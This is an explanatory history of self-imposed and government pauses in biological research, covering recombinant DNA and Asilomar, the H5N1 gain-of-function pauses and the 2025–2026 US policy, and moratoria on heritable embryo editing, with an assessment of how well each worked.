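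Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry genes into animal cells. One experiment his laboratory planned would have put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which also lives in the human gut. SV40 seems harmless in monkeys, but according to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, it causes tumours in mice and hamsters and had turned human cells cancerous in the test tube. If the altered bacteria settled in people's intestines, they might spread cancer.

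In the summer of 1971 Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where it alarmed the cancer researcher Robert Pollack. Berg was indignant when Pollack objected, but he consulted other scientists. He could not assure them that the risk was zero, and he dropped the experiment early in 1972. His group instead joined the DNA in a test tube and published the first such hybrid that year.

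In 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford made the method so simple that, in Berg's words, it became "possible for anybody to do anything". Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair, describes how scientists kept telephoning Berg for materials. Some had plans that horrified him, and when he questioned them, he found they hadn't considered the risks. Many newcomers were biochemists who had never learned to handle germs, and some still drew up liquids by sucking on a glass tube.

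### From a half-hour discussion to the Berg letter

Boyer described the new method in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private scientific meeting. Several participants wanted to discuss the dangers, so the organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour on the last morning, when many people had already left. According to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010), those present agreed to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Singer and Söll then wrote to everyone who had attended. Most supported sending the Academy a letter, but only a slim majority wanted it published. It appeared in *Science* that September.

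The Academy turned to Berg, who met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a day in April 1974. Some wanted to halt a wide range of experiments, while others thought even suggesting a halt infringed scientists' right to choose their own work. The nearest precedent was the agreement physicists made in 1940 to withhold papers on fission, but they had continued their research.

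The group published its request, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), on 26 July 1974. Its eleven signatories included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The paper treated three kinds of experiment differently.

| Experiment | Request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they do not already have | Defer | The new bacteria might spread and cause disease that is hard to treat |
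| Joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself | Defer | Bacteria might carry the viral genes into people and cause cancer or other diseases |
| Joining other animal DNA to bacterial plasmids or viruses | Weigh carefully | Animal DNA often contains sequences also found in tumour viruses |

The third kind covered far more of the work biologists wanted to do, and the committee could not agree to stop it. Katja Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that the signatories kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. The signatories also admitted that they were acting on possible dangers, with little data, and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

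The letter asked biologists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. Such a condition can take years to meet, but the signatories also proposed an international meeting early in 1975, so everyone knew when they would next discuss the pause. The signatories asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of this research in the United States, to organise safety tests and write guidelines.

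### Whether anyone broke the pause

Both Grace and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* conclude that everyone observed the pause, including scientists who disagreed with it. David Baltimore of MIT, a signatory, set aside his planned work on polio. A company that sold restriction enzymes enclosed a notice telling buyers not to use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox from a London laboratory had killed two people in 1973, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the same experiments.

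The evidence that nobody broke the pause is that no breach has been found. For universities this is fairly convincing, because scientists gain little from results they can't publish, and publishing would have exposed the experiment. That reasoning doesn't apply to secret military laboratories. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons organisation, aimed among other things to make germs resistant to antibiotics, as in the first kind of experiment in the Berg letter, and no outsider could have checked whether its scientists observed the pause.

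### How the 1975 conference reached agreement

The conference opened on 24 February 1975. Peterson counts 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. The conference was meant to decide whether the pause should end and how to make the work safe. Baltimore reminded the participants at the start that they would not discuss biological warfare or whether anyone should do genetic engineering at all.

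Three working groups had prepared differing proposals. The group on plasmids sorted experiments into six classes and wanted to forbid the most dangerous class for the time being. The group on animal viruses thought the existing rules for tumour viruses were enough, but one member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and asked for more data before any such work went ahead. Others feared that calling any experiment hazardous would make the pause permanent. Watson, who already regretted signing the letter, wanted the pause lifted with or without guidelines. He complained that nobody could measure the risks, which was true but was as much a problem for those who wanted to proceed as for those who wanted to wait.

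Berg later said that the debate turned when someone suggested assigning each type of experiment an estimated risk and matching safety precautions. Until then the participants had been arguing over whether to stop or continue. Under this system, biologists could accept strict conditions for the riskiest experiments without giving up the rest, and could expect to do more as knowledge improved.

Sydney Brenner, from Britain's Medical Research Council, also proposed breeding bacteria, plasmids and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. A weakened microbe would probably die if somebody spilled it, so containment would no longer depend only on air filters and careful people.

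On the last evening the lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained that people harmed by an experiment could sue the scientists and their institutions, and that the Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces. Alexander Capron, another law professor, told the scientists that they were not competent to judge whether the benefits justified the risks, since that was a decision for society. Dworkin's talk frightened many listeners, and by Grace's account it pushed them towards making recommendations, so public safety was evidently not their only reason for wanting rules.

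The organisers worked late into the night on a statement and presented it in the morning. They had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus, but the participants voted anyway and approved it overwhelmingly. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against. Henry Bourne, a historian of the period, claims that the atmosphere made people afraid to vote as they believed. His sources are Cohen and Boyer, who both disliked the process, so their account needs caution. But the organisers certainly controlled the result firmly. They edited the statement after the vote and declined to print one working group's dissent at length.

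The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from minimal to high. Biologists could splice frog DNA with low containment and the safest bacteria available. For DNA from mammals and birds, they would need moderate containment and a host with little ability to grow outside the laboratory, because such DNA is more likely to carry viruses that can infect people. Three kinds of experiment would still have to wait: those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, those with toxin genes, and those with more than ten litres of bacteria able to make something harmful. The organisers wanted the precautions to be strictest at first and expected that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they feared.

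The Asilomar statement let most work go ahead. *Issues in Science and Technology* describes it as an extension of the moratorium, but that is true only for the experiments on the deferred list and those that needed hosts nobody had yet bred. The next day, seven months after the Berg letter, an NIH committee adopted interim rules based on the statement.

### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The NIH took another sixteen months to produce full guidelines. In the summer of 1975 its committee adopted a draft that many biologists thought weaker than the Asilomar statement. Berg objected, and 48 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a protest. The committee tightened the draft that December. Donald Fredrickson, the new NIH director, insisted on hearing from the public as well, and put two students, two ethicists and a judge on an advisory panel with scientists. One colleague warned him that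 the scientists waiting for the rules were close to mutiny.

The guidelines appeared on 23 June 1976. They set two requirements for each experiment, one for the laboratory (P) and one for the bacteria (EK, after the K-12 strain of *E. coli*).

| Level | Laboratory | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard good practice | Standard K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut |
| 2 | Extra care, such as not creating fine droplets | K-12 altered so that about one cell in 100 million survives outside the laboratory |
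| 3 | Air pressure kept low, so that air flows in and not out | As in level 2, with safety confirmed by feeding the bacteria to animals |
| 4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving | (No fourth level) |

The guidelines required a biologist cloning random pieces of rat DNA to work in a P3 laboratory, which was built to contain microbes, and to use EK2 bacteria, which were weakened so that few could survive outside it. If she spilled a millilitre of dense EK2 culture, containing roughly a billion bacteria, into a drain, about ten cells would be expected to survive. The P3 laboratory made such an escape less likely. Neither barrier had to be perfect, since a dangerous gene could spread only if both failed.

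The weakened bacteria took longer to breed than people at Asilomar had hoped. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama produced a strain that could not build its cell wall without a chemical supplied by the laboratory, and the NIH certified it at the end of 1976. For experiments that needed such a strain, the delay was closer to two and a half years than seven months. Later work showed that the disabled strains were hardier than their makers had believed.

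The NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, but it could refuse money to scientists who ignored the guidelines. Private companies did not depend on its grants but followed the guidelines anyway, and by Grace's account more carefully than most universities, since they had more money to spend on safety and good reasons to comply. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, later gave them one of those reasons when he had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines.

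Researchers kept to the pause, but some broke the guidelines that followed. In early 1977 a group in San Francisco cloned the rat gene for insulin with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and the story reached the press that autumn. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put bone marrow cells carrying recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval, and the NIH imposed sanctions on his grants. Neither case released a dangerous microbe. The plasmid first used in San Francisco soon won approval, and Cline mainly broke rules that protect patients.

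### The Cambridge dispute

On the evening the NIH published its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan for a new gene-splicing laboratory. Vellucci, who enjoyed quarrelling with Harvard, told the press that its scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. He also argued, as Capron had at Asilomar, that everyone should have a part in the decision because everyone might suffer from the results. Two weeks later the city council voted for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended.

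The council then gave the question to a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel prizewinner who opposed the research. Although they could have recommended a ban, they accepted the work under the NIH guidelines, with additions that included a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. The council made these rules law in February 1977.

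Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. *Issues in Science and Technology* credits public participation with building the trust that made this possible, and treats the scientists' own restraint as a small part of a longer process. Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies in any case, so this growth is weak evidence of the board's effect. But the board's members, who had no scientific training, understood a technical dispute well enough to reach a moderate decision, which answers a common objection to public involvement. They took about as long as the scientists' own pause had lasted.

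By 1978, members of Congress had also introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. One proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Berg and many other biologists lobbied against these proposals, and none became law.

### Testing the danger and loosening the rules

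The biologists at Asilomar had asked for experiments on the risks. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH ran the best-known ones in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, once the centre of the American biological weapons programme. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus, because a tiny amount infects a mouse and a blood test detects the infection. They spliced the viral DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then fed the living bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice.

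They also needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA could infect mice, but 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficiently than the whole virus. Mice that ate at least a thousand times the infectious injected dose did not become infected. Accidentally swallowing the DNA was therefore much less worrying than an accident with the virus it came from.

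The historian Susan Wright argues that the tests were meant to reassure the public. In Grist, she quotes a planning meeting transcript in which one scientist called the choice of design "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Another admitted that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. She adds that some animals developed tumours and that no major journal published the disturbing results. The charge of concealment looks weak, because the NIH group published its tumour tests in hamsters in *Science* in 1979. Her complaint about the design is stronger, because a test with weakened bacteria can show whether biologists who follow the rules are safe, but not how bad an accident might be if they don't. A test with one virus also reveals little about toxins or antibiotic resistance.

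Other evidence was also reassuring. Infectious disease specialists who met in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears, such as new super-germs, would not come true. Biologists also learned that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, so their hybrids were less novel than they had thought. In a new letter, drafted in February 1978 but never published, Berg counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. By itself, that number would rule out only a risk greater than about 1 in 80 per study. The findings about how the bacteria and the DNA behaved were better grounds for confidence.

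The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level. In 1982 it removed most of the remaining restrictions but kept the guidelines as a condition of its grants. Distillations writes that they became voluntary in 1981, but Baltimore and another biologist had only proposed this.

### Why biologists kept to the pause

The field was small enough that its leading scientists could meet in one chapel, and most of them knew someone who had signed the letter. Unlike Szilard in 1939, Berg had a famous laboratory, the Academy's backing and well-known co-signatories. British laboratories paused work at the same time as American ones, so nobody fell far behind rivals.

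Public funding gave the NIH a way to enforce its guidelines, but no funder enforced the pause itself in the United States. Scientists kept to it because they expected colleagues to notice and disapprove if they broke it. They also feared that Congress would write harsher rules if they did not regulate themselves.

The pause threatened almost no existing business. Merck, Searle and other companies sent researchers to Asilomar, but nobody was selling a product made by gene splicing. Boyer helped to found the first major gene-splicing company, Genentech, in 1976, and its shares doubled on their first day of trading in October 1980. Berg believed that the prospect of such profits later made people lose interest in banning the research. He advised publicly funded scientists to find common ground with the public before commercial interests develop. The British astronomer Martin Rees also suspects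 that today's competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary consensus harder to reach.

Biologists also gave up little during the pause. It covered only two kinds of experiment, left them plenty of other work, and led to a meeting where they could argue for starting again. Grace therefore doubts that we can learn much from Asilomar about a longer halt. If the experiments had seemed seriously dangerous but nobody could prove it, the participants would have had to overcome their wish to continue their own research and a widespread belief that nobody should constrain science. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own work.

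### Was it a success?

The biologists achieved nearly everything they set out to do in the short term. They obtained the pause, used it to work out safety rules, and saw the NIH adopt those rules and later relax them. But Grace judges that the dangers were close to non-existent, so the precautions are unlikely to have prevented a disaster. She also asks what they would have done if the dangers had been real. Suppose that a dangerous organism would escape about once a month, and that better procedures halved the chance. If the organism caused stomach aches, there would be half as many, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, the procedures would delay that by only about a month on average. Precautions like those of 1976 make sense against moderate dangers or a few unlikely accidents, but against an extreme danger they would have had to be almost perfect.

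Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. His view had some support at the time. The microbiologist Bernard Davis reasoned that bacteria carrying foreign genes would compete poorly in nature, and biologists already knew that mutant organisms tend to be weak. But nobody had tested this for the new hybrids, and scientists still disagree about whether the people at Asilomar should have known better. Finding out more was worth delaying most of the work by seven months. The later restrictions are harder to defend, especially where they held up experiments for years until a weakened host was available.

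The effort had benefits that did not depend on the danger being real. It forced chemists who had moved into biology to learn how to handle microbes safely, which Berg considered one of its most important results. Berg also thought that scientists earned public trust by raising the alarm themselves. That was hard to see in 1977, when he was travelling from one hearing to another and told a senator the experience was "nightmarish and disastrous". When asked on television that year whether he regretted speaking out, he would not say. Baltimore later said that things would have been a lot worse without the warning. Nobody can check that claim, but he may be right, since an outsider could have exposed the same worries and accused the scientists of hiding them.

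The most persistent criticism concerns who made the decisions and what they left out. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) draws together objections by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and others that the people who stood to gain from the research chose which questions counted, while everyone else could only react. The guest list partly supports this criticism. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a member of the radical group Science for the People, but when he could not come they turned down the younger colleague he suggested. They also left out relevant specialists in public health and the environment. One working group warned about military uses and called for an international ban, but the conference did not take up the subject.

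Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, which experts could hope to settle. This is probably true, but the critics were objecting to that same restriction. The organisers got agreement in four days by postponing the disputes over values, which broke out in Cambridge and in Congress the following year. If they had invited everyone with a stake, they might have left Asilomar with no rules.

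When Capron organised a 25th-anniversary meeting in 2000, its participants, including many of the original organisers, concluded that the Asilomar model was no longer suitable. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, the public objected to genetically modified food for reasons well beyond containment, and scientists now had large financial interests in the outcome. Others have kept using the model for gene editing, climate engineering and, in 2017, a set of principles on AI.

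About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, at an event the historian Luis Campos helped organise. They included ethicists, social scientists and security specialists, and this time they discussed biological weapons, AI and the proposal to build "mirror" microbes from reversed molecules. Groups of participants wrote separate appeals, called entreaties, and people signed the ones they supported, but the meeting did not agree on one set of rules. The wider agenda addressed an old criticism of the 1975 conference, but the participants had no single body like the NIH to turn their appeals into conditions for funding.

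## Pauses in biology since 2012: flu research, embryo editing and mirror life

The NIH could govern gene splicing through its grants because most people doing it wanted NIH money. Since 2012, scientists and governments have tried to restrain three other kinds of biological research. Flu researchers, and later the US government, paused experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Geneticists tried to stop anyone from editing human embryos that would become children. In 2024, a group of biologists asked that nobody ever build "mirror" bacteria, which did not yet exist.

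### The flu researchers' pause of 2012

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Experiments that give a germ new or stronger abilities are called gain-of-function research. On 20 December 2011 the US government, advised by its biosecurity board, asked *Nature* and *Science* to print only the main conclusions, without details that would help others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

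A month later, 39 flu researchers promised to stop H5N1 research "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals" for 60 days, in a letter quoted in Bio-IT World's *Flu Researchers Voluntarily Pause* (2012). University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) adds that work with the viruses already shown to spread between ferrets would stop too. Fouchier and Kawaoka both signed. They had promoted the idea with Paul Keim, chairman of the biosecurity board, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, and modeled it on the gene-splicing pause of 1974.

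The pause did not cover publication. The biosecurity board changed its mind in March after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full by the end of June. Meanwhile, the researchers extended the pause without setting a new end date, so that governments could review laboratory safety. They ended it in January 2013, after just over a year, declaring in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues) that the pause's aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. Researchers who depended on US funding had to wait until February, when the US government set its conditions.

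Nobody is known to have broken the promise, and the researchers who made it were among the few able to do the work. During that year, new guidance on laboratory safety also came out, and the United States set up a system for reviewing grants for H5N1 research. But the people who wanted to resume the experiments also decided when the conditions for resuming had been met. The pause was meant partly to give them time to explain the benefits of their research, and it did not settle whether some of the experiments should be done at all.

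### How likely is an accident?

Supporters of the research argue that flu viruses keep changing in birds and other animals whatever scientists do, and that if laboratories learn which changes help a virus spread between mammals, public health officials can watch for them and prepare vaccines. Critics answer that officials sample too few animals to give much warning, that the same change can have different effects in different strains, and that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions. They also point to the H1N1 flu that returned in 1977 after a twenty-year absence. It was so similar to strains from around 1950 that it had probably been kept in a freezer, and it may have escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

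In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger. From American records, they calculated about a 0.2% chance per year that somebody in a high-containment laboratory would catch a germ being studied there. They assumed that one laboratory infection with a highly transmissible flu had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak that nobody could contain. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic in any given year. Using a range of assumptions about how many people would catch the virus and how many of those would die, they estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

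Fouchier replied that the records came from laboratories unlike his, which had extra barriers and vaccinated its staff. He calculated that his work would start a pandemic about once every 33 billion years.

The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on a handful of infections, mostly with germs other than flu, and took their figure for the chance of a wider outbreak from models. Fouchier was right that his laboratory was probably safer than average. But his figure is too small to believe because, as with the ignition of the atmosphere, the chance of a mistake in the method is much higher than the calculated chance of disaster. Even if his laboratory was 100 times safer than Lipsitch and Inglesby thought, the low end of their range would still imply about 20 expected deaths a year, which the benefits of the research would have to outweigh.

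### The funding pause of 2014–2017

In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories had several safety lapses. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, a supposedly harmless flu sample was found to be contaminated with H5N1, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make certain viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily among mammals through the air. The policy covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two dangerous lung infections. The government asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever paid for it.

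The pause was to last until the government had a new policy, but an agency could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The NIH at first stopped 21 projects and later let ten of them continue. Several of the exempted projects aimed to develop mice that could catch MERS, because researchers needed such mice to test vaccines and drugs. The other eleven projects, eight on flu and three on MERS, stayed on hold until the pause ended.

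Officials used the pause for its stated purpose. They paid for a study of risks and benefits, about a thousand pages long, and held public meetings at the National Academies. In 2016 the biosecurity board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The pause ended in December 2017, after three years and two months, when the health department introduced a review of proposals likely to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". This term means a germ able to spread widely and kill many people. Reviewers could recommend that a project go ahead, change or lose its funding.

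The new review was narrow and secretive. In its first few years it covered only three projects, two of them flu projects in the laboratories of Fouchier and Kawaoka. The department did not publish the reviewers' names. The agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to send it for review.

Deciding which experiments the pause covered had already caused trouble while it was in force. In 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation that was paying for coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, whether its experiments were covered. EcoHealth argued that they were not, and the staff agreed on condition that it report any virus that grew much better than expected. The NIH later said EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. According to the NIH, the viruses in those experiments were too different from the one that causes Covid-19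 to have been its source. But the pandemic began in Wuhan, and many people suspected that it came from a laboratory there, which nobody has proved or ruled out. That suspicion made the specialists' dispute a political issue.

### The executive order of May 2025

By 2024 the government had written a broader policy to replace the separate rules for research that could be misused and for enhanced pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* says that universities had prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order argues that unrestricted gain-of-function research could cause "widespread mortality" and blames the previous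 administration for overseeing such research too weakly.

The order also suspended federally funded research of this kind at least until the new policy was complete. NIH (2025) carried this out in June by ending support for such projects in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspending the rest. NIH then chose which grants to stop through an internal review. By Treatment Action Group's count, more than 40 awards lost their funding, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. A senior NIH official listed another 172 for possible suspension.

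Tuberculosis is a strange target for a policy meant to prevent new pandemics, because it already kills more than a million people a year. A drug-resistant strain would still be dangerous if it escaped, so some of the suspended projects may have needed review. But the suspensions also stopped work on treating people who are ill now. In July, the American Society for Microbiology wrote to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, saying that the suspensions left the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM, 2025).

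| Pause | Who imposed it | What it covered | Planned end | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39 flu researchers | H5N1 experiments that could help the virus spread among mammals | After 60 days | Just over a year |
| 2014 | The White House, through grants | Work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous | When a new policy was ready | Three years and two months |
| 2025 | The president, through grants | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research on any germ | When a new policy was ready | More than 18 months by late November 2026 |

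The replacement policy was due in September 2025 and came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, permanently bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It lists seven outcomes, including making a germ more harmful, easier to spread, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. The ban covers research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only "could potentially" have such an outcome may receive funding after an independent board reviews it.

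The policy makes cheating riskier than it was under the earlier rules. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the definitions, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal biology funding for up to five years over a violation. The board must also publish its members' names and an annual report, two requirements that correct faults in the 2017 system.

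In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments for years, welcomes the change. He says the ban would cover Fouchier's and Kawaoka's 2011 work, and he prefers broad definitions because no list of germs can anticipate everything scientists might do. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition. The microbiologists' society told CIDRAP that shutting down such broad categories would weaken outbreak response, and that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar fears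 among infectious disease experts.

Even some scientists who want stricter regulation worry that the rules' vague wording will confuse researchers about what they may do, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). They have reason to worry, because researchers must distinguish a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome, which rules out a grant, from an outcome that could potentially happen, which only requires a review. A footnote says that the benefits for vaccines and medicines should be weighed against the harms, but the table it belongs to simply marks the research as prohibited. With five years of funding at stake, a cautious university may drop harmless projects to avoid a dispute over whether they are allowed.

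The suspension continued after the policy appeared. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects flagged in 2025 will stay paused until the agency has issued its own guidance and the review board exists. Funding agencies had 90 days to set up the board and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to universities. A summary published on 17 November by the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the policy but mentions no guidance. Unlike the researchers who extended their own pause in 2012 and could end it, the scientists whose grants stopped in 2025 have no say over when NIH's conditions are met.

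The NIH is preparing to replace the gene-splicing guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. The draft in NIH (2026), open for comment until 19 October, would extend the rules to all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

### Conditions for editing embryos

Most gene therapies change only the patient's own cells. Editing the genes of an early embryo changes nearly every cell of the child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change. This is called heritable or germline editing. It became much more practical after 2012, when Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Doudna recalls in Noema that she became alarmed when researchers reported the birth of edited monkeys, because she saw no technical reason why somebody couldn't do the same with human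 embryos.

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers, led by David Baltimore, who had also helped to organise Asilomar, declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited children until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. They supported laboratory research on embryos that nobody would use to start a pregnancy.

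Experiments can help settle whether a method is safe, but nobody said how to measure agreement in society or who would declare that it had been reached. The organisers also had no power to punish anyone. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies weakened the second condition by not requiring broad public agreement. It concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight, if no reasonable alternative existed.

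### He Jiankui and the edited twins

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, a Shenzhen scientist named He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited children. Twin girls known as Lulu and Nana had been born that autumn. He had altered their CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Another woman was pregnant with a third edited child, who was born in 2019.

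The editing was meant to protect the twins from HIV, but it probably failed in one girl, who kept an unaltered copy of the gene. The changes also did not match the natural variant known to protect people, and nobody had tested their effects in a living person. The twins had no medical need for the editing. Their father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent a father from infecting an embryo by washing the sperm.

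Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none warned the public. The scientific community had clearly stated its opposition but had not given anyone a place to report a colleague. A Chinese court later found that he had also evaded oversight by forging an ethics approval.

Officials in Shenzhen stopped He Jiankui's work. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. He is now free and continues gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely.

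Doudna thinks the punishment made it clear that nobody should follow He Jiankui's example. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. No further births have been reported. This is weaker evidence of restraint than a lack of detected explosions would be under a nuclear test ban, because an edited child looks like any other. The public learned about the twins only because He's plans leaked to the press and he chose to announce the births.

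### Whether to call it a moratorium

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on using heritable editing to create children. They included Charpentier and Paul Berg, who had led the gene-splicing pause 45 years earlier. They proposed that all countries forbid the practice for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally for about two years, judged the use medically and ethically justified, and found broad agreement among its citizens. Each government would make its own pledge instead of signing a treaty.

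Most objections were about whether a moratorium was the right tool, and almost nobody objected out of a wish to start making edited babies. Baltimore had kept the word "moratorium" out of the summit's statements because he thought it suggested rigid rules that would be hard to change as the science improved. Doudna did not sign the call either, and preferred strict regulation with a path to responsible use. Others said that most countries with the necessary skills already banned the practice, or that a moratorium would not have stopped He Jiankui, who broke existing rules.

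He Jiankui ignored the existing norms, so another statement would probably not have stopped him. But the call also addressed an ambiguity left by the 2018 summit, whose organisers had condemned his experiment while asking for a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. That wording could suggest to an ambitious scientist that the remaining obstacles were technical. A promise by governments not to allow any trials for five years would have removed the ambiguity. No group of governments made the promise together, although the head of the World Health Organization asked regulators in 2019 not to permit such work until people had properly considered its implications.

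On 27 May 2025, three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing, following a meeting in Washington that included scientists, ethicists and religious leaders (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025)). Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* treats the call as an extension of the 2019 proposal. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, one of the three, gave their reasons in ISCT (2025): too little evidence of safety, few cases in which anyone would need the technique, and no global agreement on its ethics. The statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures (BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*).

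The claim about medical need rests on how inheritance works. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene and a child needs two to fall ill, about three in four of their embryos will be free of the disease, and a clinic can test the embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would add little for these couples, but it could help the few whose embryos would all be affected, for example because both parents have the disease. Doudna also mentions families who would prefer to correct a gene once instead of having every generation test its embryos, but says nobody can yet guarantee that editing is safe enough to justify this.

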